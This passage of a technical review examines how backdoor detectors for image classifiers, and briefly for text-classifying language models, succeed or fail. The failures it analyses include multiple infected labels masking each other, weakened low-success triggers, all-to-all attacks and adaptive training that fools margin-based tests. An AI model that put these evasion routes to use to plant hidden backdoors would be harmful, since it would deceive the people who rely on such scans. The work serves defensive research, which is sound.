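Small clean triggers might also help explain an older result. Qiu and colleagues used a white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the picture, about 36 pixels, to backdoor four large network designs on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. The triggers worked more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse distinguished the infected network from its clean counterpart in only one of the eight combinations, VGG19 on CIFAR-10. It flagged both versions in two of the traffic-sign combinations and neither version in the other five combinations.

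Qiu and colleagues observed that the difference between the infected and clean scores shrank as the networks got deeper. They suggest that the more abstract features of deep networks make inversion harder. But depth alone is unlikely to be the cause, since Neural Cleanse flagged 18 of 20 patch-infected networks of a 121-layer design in Xu and colleagues' tests. If clean labels in some CIFAR-10 networks need only 30 to 50 pixels, a 36-pixel trigger would not stand out even if inversion recovered it perfectly. The trigger sizes for the clean labels in Qiu and colleagues' networks would show whether this explains the smaller difference.

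### A small trigger that the optimiser misses

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and repeatedly mixes the information from all of them. In *DF-LoGiT*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) infected DeiT-Small, a vision transformer that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Their trigger has three 16×16-pixel patches, any two of which are enough to activate the backdoor. A single patch produced the infected label in less than 0.5% of pictures, while the three pairs produced it in 95.10%, 99.79% and 100%.

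Two patches cover 512 of the picture's 50,176 pixels, or about 1%, and two of the pairs meet the 99% requirement. The infected label's inverted trigger should therefore be no larger than that. Shen and colleagues scanned 100 labels, including the infected one, and got dense masks. The five labels the scan ranked most suspicious did not include the infected one. Their masks covered 52.6% to 52.9% of the pixels and worked on at least 99.89% of pictures.

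The backdoor did provide a solution about a fiftieth of the size of those masks, but the optimiser failed to find it. This is probably because adding one patch of the trigger changes the output so little that the optimiser gets almost no signal that it is halfway to a solution. Splitting the trigger into parts leaves the success requirement unchanged.

The scan's settings may be partly to blame. Shen and colleagues ran 300 steps with a weight of 0.01 on mask size and describe no adjustment during the run, whereas Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight continually. The masks differ by only 0.3 percentage points across unrelated classes, which suggests that the size penalty had little effect on any of them. The evaluation does not include a scan of the unedited network with the same settings, which would show whether the dense masks are related to the backdoor.

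Shen and colleagues then capped the mask at 2% of the pixels. The label for pencil sharpeners scored 3.052, above the cutoff of 2, although the infected label was goldfish. The inverted trigger for pencil sharpeners worked on 0.03% of pictures and the one for goldfish on none. The test correctly flagged the network as infected, but it did so because of a trigger that almost never worked. Trigger sizes are comparable only if every trigger meets the same success requirement, and a hard cap on size removes that requirement.

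### Backdoors that usually fail

Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, kept the trigger and the infected label the same and lowered the attack success rate instead. They weakened reliable backdoors by training the networks further until only a small share of triggered pictures received the infected label. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed about the same. Neural Cleanse flagged the original networks but not the weakened ones, for both patch and blended triggers. In the weakened networks, the infected label's trigger size was in the same range as the clean labels' sizes.

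Of the attacks described here, only this one directly exploits the 99% requirement. Its planted trigger, like an all-to-all trigger, moves too few pictures to the infected label to set an upper limit on the size of the inverted trigger.

Small shortfalls did no harm in the original tests, where four of the six triggers fell slightly short of 99% and the scan detected them all. Wang and colleagues found that the exact requirement matters little, but those backdoors were all strong, so the finding may not apply to weak ones.

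Riaz and Yu's results for another detector, DeBackdoor, suggest that lowering the success required of a trigger would be difficult. DeBackdoor looks for the trigger with the highest success, measured on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, so it has no fixed level that a trigger must reach.

| Dataset | Clean network | Weak backdoor | Strong backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
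| GTSRB | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.99 |

DeBackdoor classified all three weakened networks as clean. Their scores are about one and a half times those of the clean networks, so some trace of the backdoor may remain. But there is only one score per case, so it is unclear whether clean networks differ from each other by as much. Requiring only a low success rate from triggers would shrink the clean labels' triggers too, as it would in a scan for all-to-all attacks.

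The drawback for the attacker is that the trigger then seldom works. Riaz and Yu argue that the attacker can keep a copy of the network, try many triggered pictures on it and use only those that succeed. For triggered pictures that failed, about two steps of further optimisation were enough to reach the infected label, compared with about 30 for ordinary pictures on a clean network. Both the network and the pictures differ in that comparison, so it does not show how much of the reduction comes from the backdoor. An attacker who uploads a photograph to a face recogniser can choose it in advance this way, but one who puts a sticker on a road sign has much less control over the picture that a passing car's camera will take.

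## Outlier tests that keep suspect labels out of the baseline

In the traffic-sign network with 13 separate backdoors, every infected label had a smaller trigger than every clean label. The anomaly index still failed because its baseline included the infected labels. One fix is to compute the baseline without the suspect labels, so that they no longer widen the spread used to score them. The detector still compares labels within a single network, so the defender does not need a clean network for reference.

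### The ten-label example with labels left out

The table gives the anomaly index of the label at 12 in the earlier ten-label example, under four ways of computing the baseline.

| Infected labels | All ten labels in the baseline | Only the label at 12 left out | All infected labels left out | Double MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
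| 4 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 0.7 |

Leaving out only the label at 12 helps a little. With four infected labels, the other nine sizes have a median of 90 and a MAD of 20, so the index is 78 / (1.4826 × 20), or 2.6, and the rule flags the network. With five, the MAD rises to 30 and the index falls to 1.8. The rule fails only one infected label later than before because the others remain in the baseline.

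If the defender leaves every infected label out of the baseline, the MAD stays at 10 regardless of how many there are, and the index climbs to nearly 6. That column shows the best this approach can do, but it requires knowing which labels are infected, which is what the defender is trying to find out.

### Measuring the spread on the lower side only

The last column of the table uses a double MAD, which measures spread separately on each side of the median. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used a version of it for backdoor detection. It takes the median of all the sizes, keeps only the labels below it, and uses their median distance from that median as the MAD. The cutoff is still 2.

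This deals with skewed sizes, but infected labels all fall below the median, where only half of the labels lie. In the ten-label example, five labels are below the median. Once three of them are infected, the middle distance on that side, 71.5, belongs to an infected label. The label at 12 then scores 75.5 / (1.4826 × 71.5), or 0.7. Infected labels therefore determine this measure of spread once they make up about a quarter of all labels, compared with about half for the ordinary MAD.

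Chen and colleagues' detector flagged MNIST networks with three and five infected labels but missed one with seven. Neural Cleanse missed all three networks. The detector's result looks better than the arithmetic allows, but the attack was unusual. A single trigger sent each picture to a label chosen at random from the infected set, so with three infected labels, each received only about a third of the pictures. The inverted triggers for the infected labels may therefore have differed considerably in size, and one or two small ones would be enough for a detection. Chen and colleagues don't report trigger sizes for these networks.

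The comparison with Neural Cleanse is also a weak test of the statistic. Both detectors used images reconstructed from the network, because DeepInspect is designed for defenders who have no clean ones. With these images, Neural Cleanse missed even a 2×2 trigger on traffic signs, which suggests that its inversion was working badly. When Chen and colleagues supplied clean images, the two methods performed about equally well.

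### A p-value for the most extreme label

Other detectors replace the median and the MAD with a fitted curve. PT-RED did this for class pairs, and the version for labels is simpler. The detector computes a statistic for each of the $K$ labels, arranged so that large values are suspicious (for trigger sizes, the reciprocal will do). It sets aside the largest value, $r_{\max}$, and fits a null distribution $G$ to the other $K - 1$. Then it computes

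$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

and flags the network if $p$ is below 0.05. $G(r_{\max})$ is the chance that one clean label stays below the suspect's value. Raising it to the power $K - 1$ gives the chance that $K - 1$ independent clean labels all do, so $p$ is the chance that at least one of them reaches it. Statisticians call this an order-statistic p-value because it judges the largest value against the distribution of a maximum. With ten labels, $r_{\max}$ must be so large that only about 1 clean label in 176 would exceed it.

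The formula corrects for the number of tests, as PT-RED's does, but the false alarm rate would be close to 5% only if $G$ were known. The detector estimates $G$ after removing the largest value, which makes clean labels look more alike than they are. With ten labels, the estimate is also uncertain because it is fitted to only nine values. The combined effect can be calculated exactly if the clean values follow an exponential distribution. In that case, a nominal 5% test flags about 17% of clean networks with ten labels and about 8% of those with 43.

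The p-value can also handle several infected labels worse than the MAD does. Suppose we fit a gamma distribution by maximum likelihood to the reciprocals of the sizes in the ten-label example, leaving out the label at 12. With two infected labels, $p$ is about 0.009 and the test flags the network. With three, $p$ is about 0.12 and the network passes, although the original anomaly index still flags it. A maximum-likelihood fit uses every value, so the labels at 14 and 16 widen the fitted curve. The median and the MAD don't depend on how far away those labels are, as long as there are few of them.

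### Margins in place of trigger sizes

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) combined this p-value with a different statistic. A network computes a number called a logit for each label and outputs the label with the largest logit. A label's margin on a picture is its logit minus the largest logit among the other labels. For each label, MM-BD starts from 30 random-noise pictures, adjusts each one to make the label's margin as large as possible, and keeps the largest margin it finds.

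The search uses no mask, pattern or required success rate, and it needs no clean images. It therefore avoids some of the problems that warped triggers and selective source classes cause for trigger inversion.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect an infected label to have an unusually large maximum margin because the doctored pictures all contain the same trigger, whereas ordinary pictures of birds, say, vary a lot. The network overfits to the repeated pattern, which raises the infected label's logit and lowers the others. They support this with a short argument for a linear network, where the logit of label $c$ is $w_c \cdot x$. Suppose the network gets every training picture right by a margin of at least $\tau$. For a clean picture $x$ of source class $s$, and for the same picture with a trigger $v$ added and the infected label $t$, this means

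$$w_s \cdot x - w_t \cdot x \ge \tau, \qquad w_t \cdot (x + v) - w_s \cdot (x + v) \ge \tau$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $w_t \cdot v - w_s \cdot v \ge 2\tau$. The trigger by itself must therefore score higher for the infected label than for the source class by at least twice the margin guaranteed for an ordinary picture. This is suggestive but not a proof, because it compares two lower bounds. A clean label could still reach a larger margin on some strange picture that the search finds.

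The main experiments used 30 CIFAR-10 networks for each attack, and a detection counted only if the method named the right label. These are some of the results:

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (share passed) | 57% | 87% |
| Noise patch, nine source classes | 97% | 100% |
| Noise patch, one source class | 93% | 90% |
| One brightened pixel, nine source classes | 37% | 100% |
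| One brightened pixel, one source class | 57% | 83% |
| Faint blended patch, nine source classes | 33% | 100% |
| Faint blended patch, one source class | 37% | 87% |

MM-BD also detected all ten networks with a warped trigger and eight of ten with a trigger that varies from picture to picture, two kinds that Neural Cleanse often misses. It detects weak backdoors less reliably. When a clean-label attack succeeded 94% of the time, MM-BD detected all ten networks, but it detected only six of ten when the attack succeeded 65% of the time and one of ten when it succeeded 11% of the time.

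The false alarms are roughly in line with the calculation for small numbers of labels. MM-BD flagged 4 of 30 clean CIFAR-10 networks, 3 of 30 clean traffic-sign networks and none of the 40 clean networks with 100 or 200 classes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 errors to estimating the null distribution from only nine values. They suspect the traffic-sign errors arise because some signs are much more common than others in the training set, and they show that severe imbalance of this kind can by itself give a clean label an outlying margin. Tightening the cutoff on $p$ from 0.05 to 0.005 removed the false alarms on CIFAR-10 but lowered the detection rate from 91% to 82%.

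### MM-BD with more than one infected label

Each of these infected networks had one infected label. Wang, Xiang and colleagues state that the p-value is ill-posed for all-to-all attacks, because a network with no clean labels contains no information about what clean labels look like.

MM-BD tested whether the margins themselves still carried a signal. It compared margins from ten clean CIFAR-10 networks with those from ten backdoored networks in which each class was sent to a different label, with a separate patch for every class pair. The partial area under the curve, which summarises how many infected labels a threshold would catch while wrongly flagging fewer than 25% of clean ones, was 0.2470 out of a possible 0.25. This separation was nearly perfect, so the failure came from the comparison between labels rather than from the margin statistic. However, the test used clean networks, which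 MM-BD otherwise assumes the defender doesn't have.

Lin and colleagues' result, in which MM-BD judged three networks clean although all 1,000 classes were infected, fits the same explanation. In those networks, MM-BD could compare the largest margin only with the margins of other infected labels.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues report no p-values for networks in which more than one label but not all are infected, such as two to nine out of ten. If the infected labels have similar margins, the calculation with reciprocals suggests that detection could fail with two or three infected labels. The exact number would depend on how far the infected margins lie above the clean ones and on how the detector fits the curve.

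An attacker who controls training can also raise the baseline without planting more backdoors. In one of the adaptive attacks that Wang, Xiang and colleagues tried, the training objective lowered the infected label's maximum margin and raised every other label's. The backdoor still worked 96% of the time, accuracy on ordinary pictures was 88.75% (about three percentage points below normal), and $p$ was 0.34. Setting aside the most suspicious label gives no protection when the attacker has altered all the others. The attack was slow, however, with one pass through the training data taking 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for all of ordinary training.

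### Detectors from 2025 and 2026 that keep the test

More recent work has mostly changed the statistic but kept the outlier test. *No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that came second among the backdoor detectors in an international contest. It searches at an early layer of the network, starting from the features of real pictures instead of noise. It then fits an exponential distribution to all the labels' scores except the largest and flags the network if the p-value is below 0.08. The entry classified 78% of the contest's networks correctly, against about 60% for the original MM-BD.

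Nafisi and colleagues tried every distribution in a standard software library and chose the exponential distribution because it best separated clean from infected networks. Their 0.08 is therefore a tuned setting, not an estimate of how often a clean network would fail the test. The detector also assumes that only one label has unusually high confidence.

Yang and colleagues point out that a clean class with very distinctive features can also cause an infected one to be missed. If the clean class has the larger margin, the p-value test excludes the clean label from the baseline and leaves the infected one in.

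Yang and colleagues stop the search from using a class's ordinary features. In a linear network, a clean label's weights are a combination of that class's training pictures, while an infected label's weights also include a part from the triggered pictures. If the search can move only in directions orthogonal to the class's own pictures, the largest logit it can reach is zero for a clean label and positive for an infected one. For real networks, they use a few clean pictures to learn which features matter for each class, then penalise any candidate whose features resemble those. They apply this penalty to MM-BD, Neural Cleanse and PT-RED.

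In the linear case, the number of infected labels would not matter because every clean label would score zero. Clean labels in real networks will not all score exactly zero, but a statistic that pushes their scores towards a known value might eventually make it unnecessary to compare labels with each other. Yang and colleagues' detectors still look for one outlying class.

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that classify text. It uses the order-statistic p-value when there are at least five classes and a fixed threshold on the margin when there are fewer. One of its tasks has seven classes, so the detector estimates the null distribution from six values. On that task, the plain margin flagged all 10 clean models and never identified the right class in an infected one. With the penalty, the better of the two search methods flagged 1 of the 10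 clean models and detected 9 or 10 of every 10 infected ones, depending on the attack. Every infected model had one infected class. An earlier paper from the same group, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), suggested the p-value for tasks with many classes but tested only a task with two.

### A cutoff that grows with the number of values

The anomaly index can have a correction for the number of tests too. Xiang, Xiong and Li derive one for UMD, their detector for attacks on several class pairs. Suppose that $N$ clean values, once converted to anomaly indices, are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The chance that all of them stay below a cutoff $\theta$ is $\Phi(\theta)^N$. Setting this equal to $1 - \beta$, where $\beta$ is the false alarm rate the defender will accept, gives

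$$\theta = \Phi^{-1}\!\left((1 - \beta)^{1/N}\right)$$

| Clean values ($N$) | Example | Cutoff at $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Labels in CIFAR-10 | 2.6 |
| 43 | Labels in GTSRB | 3.0 |
| 90 | Class pairs in CIFAR-10 | 3.3 |
| 1,806 | Class pairs in GTSRB | 4.0 |

The cutoff grows slowly, so the correction has little effect on detection when few labels are infected. In the ten-label example with three infected labels, the index of 2.9 still exceeds a cutoff of 2.6. The correction hurts detection more when masking has already widened the spread. Under the normal model with 30% of labels infected, raising the cutoff from 2 to 3.0 increases the gap required to flag an infected label from 4.2 to 6.2 standard deviations.

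The 5% figure again understates the false alarm rate for networks with few labels. Without Akinshin's small-sample correction to the MAD, the rate for ten labels would be about 9%.

A higher cutoff does not prevent masking, so UMD combines it with a baseline that excludes suspects. It first selects a group of suspect class pairs, then computes the median and the MAD from the remaining pairs only. The group's score is the distance between its median and the baseline median, in scaled MADs, with all sizes converted to reciprocals. In UMD, $N$ is the number of pairs left in the baseline. If the group contains all ten infected pairs from an all-to-all attack on ten classes, 80 pairs remain and the cutoff is 3.2.

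### Why trigger size cannot choose the suspects

A defender could also leave out more labels. In the ten-label example with five infected, the index of the label at 12 rises from 1.8 with one label left out to 2.4 with the two smallest left out and 3.7 with the three smallest left out. Each removal takes an infected label out of the baseline, and two removals are enough to raise the index above 2.

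But the same procedure also raises the index in a clean network. Suppose the label at 12 were clean and had a size of 65, alongside clean labels at 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 110 and 120. With all ten labels in the baseline, it scores only 1.2. Leaving out the five smallest labels raises the median to 100 and lowers the MAD to 10, so the label at 65 now scores 2.36. This exceeds the adjusted cutoff of 2.32 for the five remaining values, so the test flags the clean network as infected.

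The effect is also large in the normal model. If a defender excludes the smallest 40% of triggers in a clean network with many labels and computes the baseline from the rest, about 22% of all labels fall below the usual cutoff of 2, instead of 2.3%. With a cutoff of 2.6, about 12% still do. The excluded labels look abnormal because the defender chose them for their small triggers and then compared them only with labels that have larger ones.

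In principle, a defender could correct for the selection. PT-RED does this by fixing in advance how many values to set aside and fitting the curve to account for their removal. This works only if the defender sets aside at least as many values as there are infected labels or pairs and still has enough left for a usable baseline. A defender who doesn't know the number of backdoors can't know which number is safe, and no number works when every label is infected.

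A detector can instead pick suspects by a property that clean labels with small triggers don't share. UMD first uses transferability, which is how often a pattern found for one class pair also works for another, and considers trigger size only afterwards. Xiang, Xiong and Li also tested this approach on ten CIFAR-10 networks, each with three separate triggers that had their own infected labels. They selected five groups of suspect pairs per network and excluded all five from the baseline. The test correctly identified 28 of the 30 triggers and wrongly flagged two groups.

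## Tests that judge each label by a fixed threshold

UMD still needs clean class pairs to form its baseline. A detector needs no baseline if it scores each label separately and compares the score with a threshold fixed in advance. This removes masking, because one label's small trigger no longer affects whether another label is flagged. In principle, such a test could flag every label in a network that has no clean ones, but choosing the threshold is difficult.

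Raw trigger size is poorly suited to a fixed threshold because it depends on the size of the image. In the original tests by Wang and colleagues, the infected label in the Trojan Watermark network had an inverted trigger of size 574, while an MNIST image has only 784 pixels. A threshold high enough to catch that label would flag almost any label in a digit classifier.

Dividing by the number of pixels corrects for this, because the infected labels' triggers covered 1% to 2% of the picture in both networks. But clean labels also differ between networks. In the Narcissus networks, patterns covering 3% to 5% of the picture were enough for the clean labels. On traffic signs, a planted square had to cover about 19% of the sign before its inverted trigger looked like a clean one.

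Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, compared trigger sizes across several datasets. Within one dataset, a threshold could usually separate infected labels from clean ones, but no single threshold worked for all the datasets. Masks for 96×96 images were generally larger than masks for 32×32 images, whether or not the label was infected. A defender choosing a size threshold would therefore need networks trained on the same kind of data and already known to be clean or infected.

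### Expected transferability

Xiang and colleagues propose a statistic, expected transferability (ET), whose threshold they expect to be the same everywhere. ET measures how often the smallest pattern that changes one picture's label also changes the labels of other pictures. It should be high for an infected label because a planted trigger works on most pictures.

Suppose a network has two classes, 0 and 1, and the defender wants to know whether label 1 is infected. The test uses only clean pictures of class 0:

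1. Take one picture and, from a random starting point, find a pattern as small as possible that makes the network label it 1.
2. Add the pattern to each of the other pictures and record which of them also become 1.
3. Repeat from new starting points, adding to the record, until four runs in a row find no new pictures.
4. Divide the number of recorded pictures by the number of other pictures.
5. Do the same for every picture, average the results, and flag label 1 if the average exceeds 1/2.

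With 20 pictures, for example, the patterns for 15 might work on all the other pictures, and the patterns for the remaining five might work on none. The average would be 0.75, and the test would flag the label. To check label 0, the defender repeats the procedure with pictures of class 1.

The repetition matters because many different patterns can be close to the smallest one. Formally, let $V_\epsilon(x)$ be all the patterns that change the label of picture $x$ and exceed the smallest such pattern by at most $\epsilon$ in size. The transferable set $T_\epsilon(x)$ contains every picture of the same class whose label changes under at least one of those patterns. For two pictures $X$ and $Y$ drawn independently from the class,

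$$\mathrm{ET} = P\big(Y \in T_\epsilon(X)\big)$$

The value of $\epsilon$ is not a setting. It describes how far the optimiser's solutions fall short of the true minimum.

### Why the threshold is one half

The threshold comes from an identity:

$$\mathrm{ET} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,(P_{\mathrm{MT}} - P_{\mathrm{NT}})$$

The mutual-transfer probability $P_{\mathrm{MT}}$ is the chance that each picture's pattern works on the other picture, and the non-transfer probability $P_{\mathrm{NT}}$ is the chance that neither pattern does.

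Let $A$ be the event that a pattern for $X$ works on $Y$, and $B$ the event that a pattern for $Y$ works on $X$. For any two events, $P(A) + P(B)$ equals the probability that at least one occurs plus the probability that both occur, which here is $(1 - P_{\mathrm{NT}}) + P_{\mathrm{MT}}$. $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ both equal ET because the two pictures come from the same distribution, so dividing by two gives the identity.

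So ET exceeds 1/2 exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. Because this equivalence holds for every network, clean or infected, it cannot by itself show that clean labels fall below 1/2 and infected labels above it.

Two further theorems give partial support. The first shows that $P_{\mathrm{MT}}$ approaches zero as $\epsilon$ does. Mutual transfer requires one pattern that is close to the smallest for both pictures, which is possible only if their smallest patterns differ in size by no more than $\epsilon$. If these sizes vary continuously from picture to picture, the probability of such a small difference approaches zero as $\epsilon$ shrinks. With a nearly perfect optimiser, a clean label's ET should therefore be at most about 1/2.

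But this theorem applies to infected labels too. Suppose every picture's smallest pattern were the planted trigger at a slightly different strength. The stronger of two patterns would work on both pictures and the weaker on only one, so ET would be exactly 1/2. The test therefore works only if the optimiser is imprecise enough to find the same trigger for many pictures.

The second theorem covers that case. If the planted trigger works on every picture and its size is at most $\epsilon$, then ET equals 1. The proof needs only that the trigger exceed each picture's own smallest pattern by no more than $\epsilon$. Clean labels are safest when $\epsilon$ is small, but the guarantee for infected labels requires $\epsilon$ to be large enough to meet this condition. Neither theorem shows that a real optimiser falls in the useful range between these two limits.

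Xiang and colleagues rely on observation to argue that $P_{\mathrm{NT}}$ should exceed 1/2 for clean labels. They checked this on 50 pairs of pictures in one clean network from each of six datasets. For each pair, they found the smallest pattern that worked on each picture alone and the smallest that worked on both. For most pairs, the joint pattern was larger than both individual ones, which means that neither picture's own pattern worked on the other.

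They also prove that ET cannot exceed 1/2 in a simplified clean classifier, where the two classes lie in perpendicular subspaces and each picture gets the label of the nearer subspace. The proof supports the threshold, but the claim that it works on trained networks is empirical.

### Results with two classes

The anomaly index can never flag a label in a two-class network. Xiang and colleagues built two-class problems from six datasets and tested ET with 20 clean pictures per class. One version of the test searches for a change added to the picture, and the other searches for a patch that replaces part of it. A detection counts only if the test finds every infected label.

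| Source of the two classes | Added change: infected networks detected | Added change: clean networks passed | Patch: infected networks detected | Patch: clean networks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| STL-10 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| TinyImageNet | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
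| Fashion-MNIST | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | No test | 18 of 20 |
| MNIST | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | No test | 19 of 20 |

In 170 of the 250 infected networks, both labels were infected, each with its own trigger. The test found both labels in 163 of them. Since these networks have no clean label, this is strong evidence that the test does not depend on a clean majority.

The false alarms all come from the patch version, which flagged 14 of 145 clean networks, or about 10%. A defender who doesn't know what type of trigger to expect would have to run both versions and accept that rate. Xiang and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that some classes have a shared feature that is small enough to fit inside a patch and changes the label of many pictures, which would make it a natural backdoor. If they are right, a better threshold would not solve the problem, because natural and planted patterns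 would both transfer well.

The misses come instead from failed inversions, which a fixed threshold does not repair. In one missed CIFAR-100 network, the optimiser found a pattern that looked nothing like the planted trigger and did not transfer.

### Several infected labels among many classes

For a network with more than two classes, Xiang and colleagues check each label $t$ by pooling the pictures from all other classes into one class. They tested nine infected networks and three clean ones, searching only for added changes. They used three clean pictures per class for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and one per class for CIFAR-100. The table gives the highest ET across all labels in each network.

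| Dataset | Clean network | One infected label | Two infected labels | Three infected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| STL-10 | 0.004 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

All nine infected networks are above 1/2, and all three clean ones are well below it. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the method works for arbitrary numbers of attacks, but these nine networks are weak support for that claim. The largest infected share is three labels out of ten, which Neural Cleanse could also handle on MNIST. We also can't tell from a maximum whether the test found every infected label, since one high value is enough to flag the network.

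In a second, more informative experiment, Xiang and colleagues chose five CIFAR-10 classes at random, ten times, and trained networks with zero, one or two infected labels. They compared ET with PT-RED's original p-value and with a version of PT-RED that uses the MAD.

| Decision rule | One infected label of five | Two of five | Clean networks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET above 1/2 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
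| PT-RED's p-value | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| MAD | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With 40% of the labels infected, both outlier tests mostly failed, while ET succeeded ten times out of ten. That result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Together with the two-class results, though, the experiment is reasonable evidence that ET tolerates a high share of infected labels when each infected label has a trigger that works on all classes.

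The case for a fixed threshold is weaker for large networks. A label's score does not use the other labels' scores, but additional backdoors can still change the network and make each trigger less reliable. In the CIFAR-100 network with three infected labels, one trigger succeeded only 74.7% of the time.

More labels also mean more chances of a false alarm. In the two-class tests, the patch version's false-alarm rate works out to about 5% per label. At that rate, 40% of clean ten-class networks would produce a false alarm. The per-label rate may well be lower with more classes, because a pattern has to work on pictures from many classes to score highly. Xiang and colleagues did not run the patch version on networks with more than two classes, so the rate for those networks is unknown.

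Computing time also limits the test. The test inverts a pattern for every picture and every label, usually several times, and the theoretical maximum time grows with the cube of the number of classes. Xiang and colleagues suggest using one picture per class, or fewer, when there are many classes.

### Pooled classes hide an all-to-all attack

Pooling the other classes causes the same problem for ET as for Neural Cleanse, because an all-to-all trigger sends only one of those classes to any given label. In a ten-class network, a pair of pictures drawn from the pool has about a 1 in 81 chance of both belonging to that class. If ordinary patterns rarely transfer, the backdoor raises ET by only about 0.01, far too little to reach the threshold of 1/2.

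The same calculation gives a limit for partial backdoors. If the trigger works on a share $q$ of the pooled pictures, the backdoor contributes about $q^2$ to ET, so $q$ must exceed 71%. With nine equally common source classes, a trigger that works on seven of them would contribute about 0.60 to ET, and one that works on six would contribute about 0.44. The 71% limit is more lenient than Neural Cleanse's 99% requirement, but it excludes every all-to-all attack on more than two classes.

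Results on the two-class networks don't show whether ET detects all-to-all attacks in general, because each label in those networks has only one possible source class. A defender could reproduce this condition in a larger network by testing each pair of classes separately, though natural backdoors would probably cause more false alarms, as they do in other pairwise scans. Xiang and colleagues did not try this, so their results are no evidence that ET detects all-to-all attacks.

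### Thresholds taken from other networks

A defender can measure how clean reference networks score and set the threshold just above those scores, instead of deriving it. This also avoids masking, because infected labels in the suspect network don't affect the reference scores. The defender does need suitable reference networks.

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) avoids the need for separately trained networks. Its method, calibrated trigger inversion, makes a repaired copy of the suspect network using trusted labelled pictures equal to about 1% of the training set. For each label, it then searches for a trigger that makes the suspect network output that label while the repaired copy still classifies the picture correctly. A natural pattern should change the output of both networks, but a planted trigger should change only the suspect network's. The method scores each label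 by comparing the trigger's effect on the two networks, and the highest score determines the result.

Lukas and Kerschbaum report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random infected network scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.76 across six attacks. On ImageNet, it was at least 0.95 for four attacks, but 0.55 and 0.63 for the other two. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a defender would still have to choose one.

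Each of the six attacks had a single infected label. Several infected labels should not mask each other, but the repaired copy would be a good reference only if the repair removed every backdoor. An all-to-all trigger would also leave only a weak signal, since this search pools the source classes too. An attacker who controlled the training could defeat the repair even with one infected label. Such a backdoor still succeeded at least 75% of the time after the repair, and its AUC was at most 0.66.

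Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) did test an all-to-all attack on spiking neural networks, whose neurons accumulate input over time and emit a pulse when the total passes a limit. In *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, they adapted MM-BD by measuring each label's margin in the accumulated input instead of the logits. Their standard detector applies the order-statistic p-value to the most suspicious label. For all-to-all attacks, they suggest calibrating a threshold on the margin itself.

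One test compared ten clean networks that recognise 11 hand gestures with ten in which a trigger sent each gesture to a neighbouring label. The margins of infected and clean labels overlapped somewhat, with an AUC of 0.84. In the corresponding test on CIFAR-10, MM-BD's margins separated the two almost perfectly. The comparison isn't fair to the detector, though, because the attack on the spiking gesture networks was weak, succeeding only 64% of the time on average.

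When every label is infected, a test with an AUC of 0.84 per label can detect the network more reliably than any single label, because a scan has 11 chances to catch it. If the margins are normal with equal spread and independent of each other, a threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate per clean network would catch only about 12% of infected labels but flag about 74% of infected networks. These figures are only a rough indication, because the labels in one network are surely not independent and Li and colleagues report no results at a chosen threshold.

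Their calibration requires clean networks for the same task, which they otherwise assume the defender lacks. As they point out, a defender with such a network could use it instead of the suspect one. Calibration makes more sense for a site that hosts and checks many people's models.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) compares its detector more directly with outlier scoring, on CIFAR-10 networks with all ten classes attacked. It reports Youden's J, the share of infected networks flagged plus the share of clean networks passed, minus one. The proposed detector reached a perfect 1.00 with four of the five kinds of test picture. SODA, which looks for outliers among the classes, scored 0.14 on ordinary networks and 0.21 on networks trained to resist adversarial changes. The proposed detector's best score on CIFAR-10 networks with at most one backdoor was 0.86,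 so attacking every class appears to have made its task easier.

### DFBScanner and the final layer's weights

DFBScanner, which Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, does not invert triggers or run the network at all. It examines only the final layer, which turns the network's features $f(x)$ into a logit for each label $i$:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot f(x) + b_i$$

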